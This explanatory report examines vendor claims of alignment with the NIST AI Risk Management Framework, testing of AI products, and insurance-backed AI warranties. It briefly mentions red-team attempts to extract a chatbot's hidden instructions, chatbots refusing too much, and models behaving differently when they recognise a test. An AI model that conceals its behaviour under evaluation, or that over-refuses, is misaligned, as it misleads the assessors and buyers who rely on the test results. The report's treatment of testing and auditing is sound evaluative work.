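Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, matches all 72 subcategories to a set of controls called the AI Adoption Controls Framework. For Govern 1.1, on legal requirements, the table lists one control as a direct match and another as a partial one. In total, 47 subcategories have a direct match and 25 have only a partial one, and Saxton rates the confidence of each entry. This is more open than simply stating that the two frameworks align. But Saxton also wrote the controls, and reviewed the crosswalk a day after drafting it with the help of AI. A direct match also means only that the set includes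 a suitable control, which a company that adopts the set could still carry out badly.

The Responsible AI Institute made a coarser match, between the dimensions of its assessment and NIST's seven characteristics. Some of the six dimensions it used in 2022 have obvious counterparts: bias and fairness would go with "fair, with harmful bias managed", and explainability and interpretability has almost the same name in both. Consumer protection would have to be split up, because its questions about privacy fit one characteristic, its questions about openness with users fit another, and possible harm to individuals fits several. In its 2022 comments, the Institute suggested that NIST add system operations and consumer protection to the list of characteristics. NIST made neither a separate characteristic, and the Institute later rearranged its own framework to follow NIST's.

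The Responsible AI Institute said it made the change because practitioners faced too many frameworks and it didn't want to add to the confusion, which is a sensible reason. It described NIST's framework as setting objectives and its own assessment as a guide to achieving them.

However, an assessment can match NIST's characteristics, which describe a good system, without matching the four functions, which describe the work an organisation should do. Suppose an assessment's "Fair" section asks only whether the team includes an expert in discrimination law. The heading matches a NIST characteristic, but nobody has evaluated the system for bias, as Measure 2.11 requires. The Institute's account of its mapping covers the characteristics but does not mention Govern, Map, Measure or Manage. This kind of mapping is legitimate and helps people translate between documents. NIST itself has published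 one that relates its characteristics to principles from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and to the proposed EU AI Act. But such a mapping doesn't show that a vendor has done the work the functions describe.

Sometimes "aligned" means even less than a crosswalk. Schwartz and colleagues wrote that the Institute's certification programme "aligns with and incorporates the concepts and approach" of NIST's framework. They attributed this to the principles, laws and norms on which the programme was based. The Institute had published the programme's rules before NIST finished the framework. Two documents that draw on the same sources will agree on a good deal, but they can still differ on what an organisation has to prove.

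The article also makes the better argument that NIST's framework is general, whereas the certification is a measurable assessment of a specific use. This is true, and it means an assessor can add the criteria that NIST left out. But then the buyer is relying on the assessor's criteria and pass mark, neither of which NIST vouches for.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists crosswalks submitted by other organisations, including one from Microsoft to ISO/IEC 42001 and one from Singapore's government to its AI Verify testing framework. *Crosswalk Documents* states that listing a crosswalk does not imply that NIST endorses the other resource or that either document fully covers the other. NIST staff check that each submission describes the AI RMF accurately and is not an advertisement, and that the other resource is free to use.

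In June 2026, the list had no crosswalk from the Responsible AI Institute. Submission is optional, and an assessment open only to members would not qualify, so the absence doesn't count against the Institute. But a buyer can't assume NIST has looked at the Institute's mapping. Even a vendor whose assessor is on the list can't present the listing as a NIST recommendation.

### Three strengths of "aligned"

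Suppose that three vendors offer coding software to the same hospital, and that each cites Measure 2.3, the subcategory on performance in realistic conditions.

The first vendor has a written policy to test every new release on realistic charts before customers receive it, and an assessor confirms that the policy exists by reading it. The hospital learns that the vendor knows it should test. The policy doesn't satisfy a strict reading of Measure 2.3, because nobody has measured anything yet. But an assessor may ask only whether the vendor has such a policy, and a crosswalk can still match that question to Measure 2.3 because both are about realistic testing.

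The second vendor tested its software on 2,000 charts from two other hospitals, and the software coded 88% of them without any error. This is evidence, and much better than a promise, but the vendor had set no threshold, so no result could have counted as a failure. The software may also do worse for the buyer if the buyer treats more complicated cases than those two hospitals.

The third vendor and the hospital agreed before the test that the software must code at least 95% of charts without error. The hospital picked 400 of its own recent charts at random, and expert coders checked the software's results. It got 390 right, or 97.5%. Allowing for chance in the choice of charts, the tested version's true rate on charts like these is probably between about 95.5% and 98.6%, which is above the agreed 95% minimum.

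All three vendors can advertise their products as aligned with the NIST framework, since NIST sets no test for using the word. The third has done more than Measure 2.3 requires, but its label is the same as the first vendor's. Vendors therefore have little reason to pay for a test in the buyer's setting when a written policy would earn the same label. A buyer offered the Responsible AI Institute's NIST-aligned assessment in 2023 would have needed to ask which of these three kinds of evidence it was based on.

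### What a shared vocabulary is good for

Defenders of the framework can reply that it was never meant to be a test. Schwartz and colleagues describe it as a common set of concepts, terms and resources, which helps buyers compare vendors. Without it, the first vendor might report on "model quality", the second on "robustness" and the third on a "trust score". If all three answer under the same 22 Measure subcategories, the hospital can compare their answers.

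A common list also exposes gaps. If two vendors describe a bias test under Measure 2.11 and the third leaves that entry blank, the hospital knows to ask the third about bias testing. It might not have thought to ask otherwise, especially if it rarely buys AI. NIST suggests a more formal version, in which an organisation writes a Current Profile of what it does now and a Target Profile of what it wants to achieve, then plans how to close the gaps.

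The framework can also help buyers learn what an honest vendor hasn't tested. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure. If a vendor writes that it has never tested its software on children's charts, a children's hospital learns of an important gap that the vendor's marketing would probably leave out.

This is a good reason to use the framework in purchasing, but a weaker reason to trust a badge. Buyers can compare vendors only if the vendors share their answers to each subcategory, and a badge replaces those answers with a single word. Even the full answers may show only that each vendor has something to report. A hospital should therefore ask vendors to mark each answer as a policy, a completed test or a result that met an agreed threshold. A policy, with evidence that people follow it, is all a buyer could expect for most of Govern, but it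 is not enough for Measure 2.3.

When NIST released version 1.0 of the framework, it left to future work the question of how effective the framework is, including whether it makes AI more trustworthy. The framework's outcomes are mostly sensible, and a vendor that achieves all of them will probably notice faults that a careless competitor misses, but the framework came without data on how much difference this makes. NIST also wrote that using the framework alone would not create the culture, accountability or incentives that effective risk management needs.

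### A framework under revision

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above the online text of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The change would most clearly affect Govern 3, a category that gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. Removing only these references would not change the subcategories on independent assessors and realistic testing.

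By June 2026, NIST had stated on the framework's main page that version 1.0 "is being revised". In April, it had also released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to guide infrastructure operators towards specific ways of managing risk when they use AI. A concept note only outlines a plan, so a vendor that claims to be aligned with it is claiming very little.

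NIST has invited public comment on its December draft of version 2.0 of the framework. The diagram published with the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The changes are probably substantial, because under its own rules NIST changes the first digit only for a major revision. NIST may still alter the draft after the comments, so a vendor that already advertises alignment with 2.0 may have to check its claim again.

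A product that an assessor compared with version 1.0 in 2024 still matches that version as well as it did then, even after NIST releases a new one. But a claim that gives no version becomes ambiguous, because buyers may assume that it refers to the latest one. The assessor also has to redo the crosswalk, which can take a long time. In January 2023, NIST published a crosswalk to the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management. NIST's list now marks that crosswalk as superseded, and the revised one is dated August 2025. NIST also plans to update the Playbook only after revising the framework, so for a while an assessor could be working with questions based on one version and guidance based on another.

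This would affect the three vendors differently. The one with only a policy may have to rewrite it and map it to the framework again. The 400-chart test result would still be valid, because the software made the same ten errors whatever number NIST gives the subcategory. A hospital that writes "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" into a contract should therefore name the version, attach the crosswalk, and state the accuracy it needs in a separate clause.

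## What can testing show that a review of documents cannot, and how long does the result last?

A review of documents can establish what a vendor claims about its product and whether it has a procedure for testing it. A test can show that a claim is wrong for a particular buyer. Researchers at the University of Michigan showed this in 2021 when they tested a model from Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital software. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals were using it at the time.

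### The vendor's figure and the hospital's

Epic's information sheet gave its sepsis model an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 76% to 83%. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing would get 50%. Karandeep Singh and colleagues compared the model's scores with the records of nearly 40,000 hospitalisations and got 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

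Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted, when an alert would no longer help. A careful reader of Epic's methods might have spotted the problem with the definition, but could not have worked out the 63% figure from them.

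Michigan's result didn't hold everywhere either. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's AUC in outside tests varied from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%, the top of Epic's range.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They found AUCs of 82% to 92%, while Epic had reported 83% to 86%. This time the vendor's figures were about right, though they understated performance at two of the four sites.

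But a hospital would still have needed its own test to use the model well. The model scores patients from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's alert score, it would have caught fewer cases. All four health systems had also adjusted the model to their own past patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step.

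The AUCs also leave some patients out. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

### Four kinds of test

The most basic test measures accuracy on data that the vendor has never seen, because a model may have learned the answers to data it was trained on. The earlier test of coding software on 400 of a hospital's own charts was of this kind. Ideally, the expert coders work through the charts without seeing the software's answers, which could influence their own. The assessor doesn't need to see inside the software, but it does need the charts and the coders' time.

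A good score on a public benchmark is a poor substitute for testing the product itself. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, standard benchmarks rarely cover a whole AI system or apply directly to its real use.

Suitable test data are hard to get. In a trial in Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of a government agency, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 outside testing firms. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) states that 13 of the 17 organisations had trouble finding or generating relevant test data. Changi General Hospital, which used AI to summarise medical reports, had old records to test it on but still needed new annotations for some of them.

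To compare error rates between groups, the assessor splits the results by sex, race, age or another characteristic. This takes no extra access to the product, but the assessor must know which group each case belongs to and have enough cases from each. Sometimes the assessor instead compares how often the product selects people from each group. In the Singapore pilot, a firm testing a tool that screens job candidates did this with impact ratios, which audits of hiring tools often use. The assessor doesn't need to know which candidates were good to calculate these ratios, but without that information the ratios can't show which rejections were mistakes.

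A robustness test shows whether a product handles altered or unusual inputs. One firm in the pilot took 100 typical queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant, then removed values and added numerical and logical errors. Another invented types of traveller who might use Changi Airport's chatbot and generated many questions for them. The assessor needs a starting set of ordinary cases and enough access to run many variations. The assessor should also run the same input more than once, because generative AI can answer the same question differently each time.

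Finally, the assessor can try to provoke harmful output, which is known as red-teaming. One firm made thousands of attempts on the airport's chatbot across six areas of content safety, and another tried to get a manufacturer's chatbot to reveal trade secrets and its hidden instructions. Red-teaming requires the vendor's permission and a connection that can handle many queries. Testers should also check for excessive refusals, because a chatbot can avoid harmful output by refusing nearly everything. The airport tests therefore measured how many of the refused requests the chatbot should have answered. Insurers use similar methods, and Armilla advertises tests of accuracy, fairness and resilience as well as red-teaming.

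When a product writes free text, testers also need a way to mark its answers. Human experts are the most reliable markers but are slow, so testers of 14 applications in the pilot used a language model as a judge, usually with people checking some of its marks. The marks depend heavily on the judge's instructions. For example, "faithful" can mean that the source supports a summary or only that the source doesn't contradict it, and a summary with one invented detail could fail the first standard but pass the second. An average score can also give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong number of polyps may make a colonoscopy summary useless.

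A judge's mistakes also distort the result, and testing more cases won't correct this. If a product is right 92% of the time and the judge wrongly marks 5% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, the measured accuracy will be about 88% (0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05).

People may also use a product in ways that testers did not foresee. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot that tried to capture some of this with seven applications from five organisations. The pilot combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing, and used questionnaires to ask the human testers what they thought.

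### What outputs don't reveal

An assessor that sees only a product's outputs can estimate how often it fails, but often can't tell why. At Changi General Hospital, an AI product extracted key facts from a patient's reports and then recommended follow-up care based on medical guidelines. The testing firm first compared the final output with an expert's answer. It then added checks on whether the extracted facts were correct and whether the recommendation followed from them under the guidelines. Without these checks, the AI could pass by recommending the right care even if it had misread a report.

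This kind of access matters even more for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. In the pilot, a firm that red-teamed a scam checker used its knowledge of how work passed from one step to the next to refine its attacks. A tester who sees only outputs also has little way to confirm that the tested version is the one customers use.

Testers didn't always get the access they wanted, even in a pilot that organisations had chosen to join. Confidentiality, privacy or security rules caused difficulties with five applications, and connecting to the product caused difficulties with five, though these two groups may overlap. In four cases the testers could not see enough of the intermediate steps.

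AI Verify Foundation can show that outside testing is practical, often taking 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. The pilot's organisers did not ask for the test results, so the foundation cannot report how often the products failed. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme in July 2025.

Interviews and documents can still reveal faults that tests of outputs would miss. Kim and colleagues interviewed four people about the document-tagging tool that nobody had asked for. They learned that the company wanted to show it was doing something with AI, so it had pushed ahead with little evidence that the project was feasible. They also interviewed seven people at the housing agency, where one user wanted to know how the model affected applicants but had no way to find out. A tool could have either problem and still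 score well on accuracy.

These trials don't show that fixing such problems makes a product work better. The company had already retired the tagging tool, and the agency was still testing the housing tool. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a real test of their method would be a randomised study that follows organisations over time.

### How many cases are enough?

If coding software gets 368 of 400 randomly chosen charts right, its observed accuracy is 92%. Its true accuracy on all such charts may be a little higher or lower, because another 400 charts would have given a slightly different result. For a sample of this size, the usual formula for a 95% interval works well, where p is the observed accuracy and n the number of cases:

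p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here the margin is about 2.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 89% to 95%. If the contract requires 90%, the test doesn't show whether the software meets it. Halving the margin takes four times as many charts, and reducing it to one point takes about 2,800 in total.

The uncertainty is much greater for a small group. If 40 of the 400 charts belong to children and the software gets 37 of them right, the observed accuracy is almost the same, at 92.5%. The simple formula is unreliable with so few cases. The Wilson interval, which handles them better, gives a range of about 80% to 97%, so the software could be getting nearly one in five children's charts wrong.

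Even a huge study can include too few patients from some groups to measure a model's accuracy for them. MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed 103,818 visits to the test of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, but only 30 of them were by Asian patients with sepsis. If the model had caught 18 of those 30, or 60%, its true rate for such patients could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. Wong and colleagues found no major differences between groups beyond those that tracked how common sepsis was in each, but they could easily have missed a sizeable gap in a small group.

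Measuring rare failures takes even more test cases. Suppose a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 300 trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the test can't confidently rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 dangerous answers in a million uses. In general, if there are no failures in n trials, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence.

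Finding rare failures takes many test prompts. For a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts, because the chance of seeing none in n prompts, 0.9999^n, has to fall to 0.0001. In a guest article for AI Verify Foundation, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI put the number at about 10,000, but that many prompts give only a 63% chance. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands.

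All these calculations assume that the cases are independent and drawn at random from real use. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten questions provide much less evidence than 300 separate questions. Red-team prompts aren't a random sample of real use, because attackers choose the ones they think most likely to work. So 300 failed attacks don't mean that the next attacker has less than a 1% chance of success.

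Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a large, well-chosen sample may misrepresent how they behave in use.

### The AI Assurance Levels

A buyer who reads "independently tested" can't tell how thoroughly the assessor examined the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would make this clear. The levels are designed for audits of companies that build frontier AI, which the paper defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

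| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Ability to query several versions of the system, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the system's inner workings, internal records and interviews with staff | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
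| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, plus surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and AAL-2 a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or underwrite AI and could benefit from more auditing, but in defining the levels they openly state what each kind of audit can't detect.

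For ordinary products, the most useful part of the scheme is its candour about what assessors did and did not check. An assessor of coding software could easily add a sentence to its report such as "We queried the product for two weeks and did not check whether customers use the same version." Buyers would learn much more from that sentence than from a badge.

The prices don't carry over to billing software, since few of its vendors could spend $300,000 on an audit. The order of the levels doesn't fully carry over either. The higher levels are better at exposing hidden systems and dishonest companies, which matters greatly when a developer's AI could help with cyberattacks. A hospital mostly wants to know how many charts the software will get wrong, and running 400 of its own charts through the product, with no inside access, would answer that better than months of interviews.

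Vendors that build on another company's model may also be unable to reach the higher levels. They can show an assessor their own instructions, data and records, but the assessor needs the model developer's cooperation to examine the model's inner workings.

### Why results expire

The clearest reason for a test result to expire is a new version of the model. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model, and more than 100 were still using the first. The good results from 2026 give no assurance to a hospital using the first version.

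A product can also change while its model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and say it can come from changes to a system's instructions, filters, information sources, memory and tools. For example, a vendor might instruct its chatbot to give shorter answers, and the chatbot might then start leaving out warnings.

Giving an AI product new tools can make the same error more serious. A person can correct wrong billing codes when software only suggests them, but if the vendor turns that software into an agent that submits claims to insurers, the wrong codes go out with the claims. The software is as accurate as before, but the earlier test didn't check whether the agent submits claims twice or stops when it should.

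A result can also become outdated while the product stays the same, if new kinds of patient arrive, billing codes are revised, or staff change their habits in response to the AI. Wong and colleagues warn that sepsis alerts may have made the model look more accurate by influencing when doctors ordered antibiotics and tests, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis.

Vendors that rent a base model have less control over this, because the developer may update or withdraw the model on its own schedule. A vendor may not notice a small change until customers complain. A buyer can ask whether the vendor can stay on a fixed version, how much notice of changes it gets, and whether it repeats its tests before switching.

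### Annual review or continuous monitoring?

An annual review suits things that change slowly, such as who in a company is responsible for safety, but it is a poor fit for a product the vendor updates every month. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of checks to the pace of change. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, do extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for what changes fastest.

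They also want each certificate to specify the version and settings it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. They say there is no consensus, however, on which changes are material. If every small edit counted, vendors would either pay for constant reassessment or put off useful fixes. For the coding software, a reasonable list of material changes might include a new base model, a new tool and any fall in accuracy below the contract's threshold.

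Continuous monitoring can find problems much sooner than an annual test. If the software codes 7,000 charts a month and an update soon after its annual test cuts its accuracy from 95% to 90%, the update adds 350 faulty charts a month, or nearly 4,000 over the eleven months until the next test. The hospital could have an expert check 100 random charts each month and investigate if ten or more were wrong. It would have about a 55% chance of noticing the drop in the first month and a 91% chance within three.

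The monthly check requires the expert to review 1,200 charts a year. Even if the software stays at 95%, there is about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm in that time. A higher limit would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real problems.

Automated monitoring avoids some of this work but measures less. Software can record that the vendor has changed a model, that the number of alerts has doubled or that more charts than usual are for children. It can't establish that a chart is wrong unless it has a reliable answer to compare the chart with.

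Methods for monitoring AI after release are also still unsettled. NIST held three workshops on the subject with practitioners in 2025, and *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants repeatedly asked for guidance. A hospital can check 100 charts a month without waiting for that guidance, but it needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates and lets the hospital share its results with an outside assessor.

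## What does an insurance-backed AI warranty pay for?

An insurance-backed AI warranty pays the buyer a limited sum if a product fails to meet a measure agreed in advance. Under the only detailed terms available for Armilla's warranty, the limit is one year's fee for the product, even if the product's errors cost the buyer more. Other insurers offer cover that can pay more, but some of it pays the vendor instead of the buyer.

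### From the vendor's promise to the insurer's money

The vendor guarantees a level of performance, such as 92% accuracy. An assessor tests whether the product can meet it, and an insurer agrees to fund the payment if the product later falls short. A reinsurer may take on part of the insurer's risk. Armilla both tests the product and issues the warranty, and larger insurers fund the payments.

Buyers need to know who owes them payment. In a 2024 sample of Armilla AI's terms, the buyer is the "named insured" and claims directly from Armilla. Armilla now describes an arrangement in which the vendor makes the promise in its contract and the warranty "funds the remedy". The difference matters most if the vendor goes bankrupt. A hospital with a direct claim on Armilla could still be paid, while one with only the vendor's promise might have to claim alongside the vendor's other creditors.

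The contract should also name the insurer, because Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* lists Swiss Re as a backer but the company's separate brief on the warranty does not.

### The terms of a sample warranty

The full wording of Armilla's warranty does not appear to be public. The closest substitute is the *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) from One80 Intermediaries, a US broker that offers the product. The term sheet is incomplete and subject to change, and it leaves many details to an appendix written for each deal.

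| Term | What the sample provides | What the buyer still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The performance and fairness metrics in Armilla's assessment | The exact definitions and figures |
| Dataset | The training and test data that Armilla evaluated | Whether results on the buyer's own data count |
| Period | One year, renewable | Whether one bad month is enough for a claim |
| Who measures | Nothing specified | Who checks the outputs, and who pays for it |
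| Trigger | The product does not perform in line with the metrics | How to allow for chance in a sample |
| Cap | The annual cost of the model, with no deductible | Whether a narrow miss earns the full amount |
| Buyer's duties | Notify the vendor, give it time to fix the fault, then file a claim | How long the vendor has, and whether a fix ends the claim |
| Model changes | No cover if the vendor's change alters the measured performance | How a new version gets covered |

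The choice of dataset can make a guarantee nearly worthless. Armilla's *AI Warranties Gain Ground* (2025) gives the example of a model guaranteed to reach 92% accuracy "across a defined dataset". If that dataset is the fixed set of cases the assessor has already used, unchanged software will probably keep passing however badly it performs at the hospital. A guarantee of 92% on the hospital's own charts is worth much more. Armilla's *Solutions for AI assessment & risk transfer* refers to metrics "not met in production", which is the wording a buyer should want.

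The payout also depends on the measurement period. Software that is 95% accurate for nine months and 84% accurate for three averages just over 92% if the workload is steady. A guarantee on the yearly average would pay the hospital nothing for the three bad months.

Measuring accuracy on a sample can produce the wrong result for either side. If the software's true accuracy is 93%, a random sample of 400 charts has about a one in five chance of showing less than 92%, and the vendor would fail the test even though its software is accurate enough. If the true accuracy is 91%, the sample has about a 27% chance of showing 92% or more, and the hospital would not be paid for a real shortfall. The contract can specify whether the measured accuracy or the lower end of its confidence interval must reach 92%.

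The sample's exclusions cover failures that result from:

- missing, inaccurate, incomplete or misleading data, compared with the data Armilla evaluated
- use that goes against the vendor's terms, Armilla's report or the intended purpose, or that falls within the product's stated limitations
- an outage of the systems that host the model
- a cyberattack, an adversarial attack or anything the buyer's cyber policy covers
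- the vendor's own changes to the model
- processing steps before or after the model that are outside the vendor's agreement
- war, fire, disease and similar events

Some of these exclusions are reasonable. A vendor shouldn't have to refund a hospital that feeds its software half-scanned charts. But the exclusions for data and model changes closely match the most likely reasons a good product would start to perform badly.

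Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), a professional body for actuaries, distinguish two kinds of change. *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs, P(X), as when a hospital opens a children's ward. *Concept drift* is a change in the correct answers for given inputs, P(Y|X), as when billing codes are revised. The hospital's data are not "inaccurate" in either case, but an insurer could argue that the original test data had no children's charts, so the new data fall outside what Armilla evaluated. The sample doesn't settle this, so a buyer should ask for explicit cover for both kinds of change.

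The exclusion for model changes is harder to defend from the buyer's side. The vendor decides when to update the software, and the hospital may not know about it. If an update cuts accuracy from 95% to 85%, the hospital loses its cover because of a change it couldn't prevent. The insurer's position is also reasonable, because it priced the cover for the version that Armilla tested. A sensible compromise would require the vendor to have each major version retested, and to pay the refund itself if it skips the retest.

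Another clause in the sample might restrict the promise much further. Under it, Armilla is "only warranting the effectiveness and accuracy of the AI Verification Services", meaning its own testing. Elsewhere in the document, Armilla promises that the vendor's services will perform in line with the metrics. If the warranty covers only the testing, the hospital would receive nothing for a product that passed a sound test in January and declined in June. The rest of the terms fit better with a warranty that also covers later performance, because otherwise there would be little reason to exclude so many later failures. A buyer should still have the clause removed or explained before signing.

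These terms may have changed since 2024. The sample excludes adversarial attacks, but in an example Armilla AI now gives, the developer of a bank's AI assistant used the warranty to support claims about the assistant's resistance to jailbreaking, a kind of adversarial attack.

The public summaries of warranted products don't supply the missing details. Armilla's *Accend's Business Risk Evaluation System* (2024) reports that a tool for rating the risk of business customers passed every part of its assessment with "high accuracy". It doesn't give the accuracy, the threshold, the test data or the cap on payouts, so a bank could learn from it that the tool has a warranty, but not what would trigger it.

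### What a buyer would recover

In an invented example, a hospital pays $200,000 a year for coding software that is guaranteed to code 92% of charts without errors. The software codes 84,000 charts that year but gets only 85% right, so 5,880 more charts have errors than the guarantee allows. Each of these costs the hospital $340 in corrections and lost payments, for a total of about $2 million. The warranty caps the payout at the annual fee, so the hospital can recover at most $200,000.

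share recovered = min(cap, loss) / loss = $200,000 / $2,000,000 = 10%

The hospital bears the other $1.8 million. Even if the software had been exactly 92% accurate, 6,720 charts would have been faulty, and the warranty pays nothing for those because the parties agreed to tolerate them.

The hospital could easily recover less than a tenth. Under the 2024 terms, it would receive nothing if the accuracy fell because the vendor had replaced the model. It would also receive nothing if the software stayed at 93% but one of its errors led to a $2 million loss, because an average doesn't reflect how serious each error is.

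A fee refund is more useful when errors cost the buyer little. If the shortfall cost the hospital $50,000, the cap would more than cover the loss, and the refund would let the hospital drop a bad product without having wasted its budget. The price is also low. In the One80 sample, the premium is 3% to 5% of the subscription, or $6,000 to $10,000 here, plus $10,000 to $20,000 for an assessment that can serve several customers of the same product.

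But a refund is a poor reason to skip a pilot, though Armilla (2025) promoted one of its warranties as eliminating the need for lengthy pilot phases. In the hospital example, a pilot on a few hundred charts would have shown that accuracy was about 85% before the hospital lost most of the $2 million.

### Warranties and liability insurance

A buyer can be paid under a warranty without proving that the vendor was careless, and sometimes without proving that the shortfall caused it any loss.

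Liability insurance protects the vendor instead, so the hospital first has to make a claim against the vendor, which can dispute it. The insurer pays only once the vendor settles or loses, and then only above the deductible and up to the limit. This can take years, but the hospital can recover much more money because the claim is for its actual loss. But if the hospital's contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fee, as software contracts often do, the insurer will usually pay no more than that.

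A vendor's older policies may not cover its guarantees. Technology companies commonly carry *errors and omissions* (E&O) insurance, which pays when their mistakes cause customers a loss. According to Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance*, these policies typically exclude liability that a company takes on by promising in a contract to compensate its customer. A vendor could therefore sign a guarantee and show the hospital its E&O certificate, yet have no insurance for the guarantee. Armilla sells a product to fill this gap, but its warning is still useful. The hospital can ask the vendor's broker to confirm in writing that the policy covers the guarantee.

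### Armilla's move into liability cover

Armilla began with the 2023 warranty, which it combined with the Responsible AI Institute's assessments that December. *Armilla AI*, published by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, says that Armilla designed the warranty and a liability policy that year in a Lloyd's accelerator programme. In 2024 Armilla became a Lloyd's *coverholder*, a firm that can write policies on behalf of Lloyd's underwriters, whose capital pays the claims.

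The liability policy followed in April 2025. It applies when an AI application underperforms, such as through a hallucination or a critical error that leads to damages, according to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*. In January 2026, Armilla raised the maximum to $25 million per organisation and extended the policy to AI agents' mistakes, data leaks without a security breach, property damage and some regulatory fines (Armilla, 2026).

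The $25 million figure can mislead buyers, because Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists a separate limit of up to $5 million per model. If one fault in the coding software cost ten hospitals $2 million each, they would lose $20 million, but the policy would pay at most $5 million because all the claims concern the same model. Legal costs appear to count towards the same limit. An AI fault is quite likely to affect many customers, because they may all be using the same model and it will repeat a mistake until someone corrects it.

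The liability policy may also depend on a metric. In one of Armilla's illustrative scenarios, an AI purchasing agent falls below its agreed "Model Metric" for order accuracy and sends orders to the wrong suppliers, and the policy pays the clients' claims. It's unclear from the scenario whether the policy would pay if the agent stayed above the metric but made one ruinous order. A vendor should ask about this before buying the policy, and so should a customer who relies on it.

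In February 2026, Armilla and Chaucer launched Vanguard AI, which combines two policies (Armilla, 2026). Chaucer's policy covers cyberattacks, outages and failures of technology services. Armilla's covers wrong AI outputs and AI agents' actions where no cyber event has occurred. Armilla's policy has its own limit of $25 million or more, so AI losses don't use up the $10 million for cyber claims.

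Preset rules divide a loss that involves both. Without them, if an attacker altered the billing rules that a coding tool relies on, for example, two insurers could each argue that the other should pay. Agreeing on the division beforehand is an improvement for the insured company. But the announcement doesn't include the rules, and the arrangement gives the vendor's customers no right to payment.

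### Munich Re's aiSure

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured AI models for longer, starting in 2018 with a policy for a model that detects fraud. Munich Re's *aiSure* divides the current product into cover for a vendor's guarantees, cover for a company's own losses from the AI it uses, and cover for legal liabilities such as discrimination claims.

To set a price, Munich Re first examines how the vendor builds, updates and monitors the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses records of past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. A new product, or one that changes often, may not have those records.

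Insurance for guarantees can cover losses as well as fees. In Munich Re's example, a vendor guarantees that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and if the model misses one, the payout equals the resulting loss. With a similar guarantee and a high enough limit, the hospital in the earlier example could recover the whole $2 million.

A 100% guarantee sets the point at which payment begins and does not mean that the product is perfect. The podcast Data Science Conversations lists a 100% guarantee for software that finds faults in solar panels and a 99.9% guarantee for card-fraud prevention. Munich Re says no model can be perfect. The insurer expects to pay for some misses and charges accordingly.

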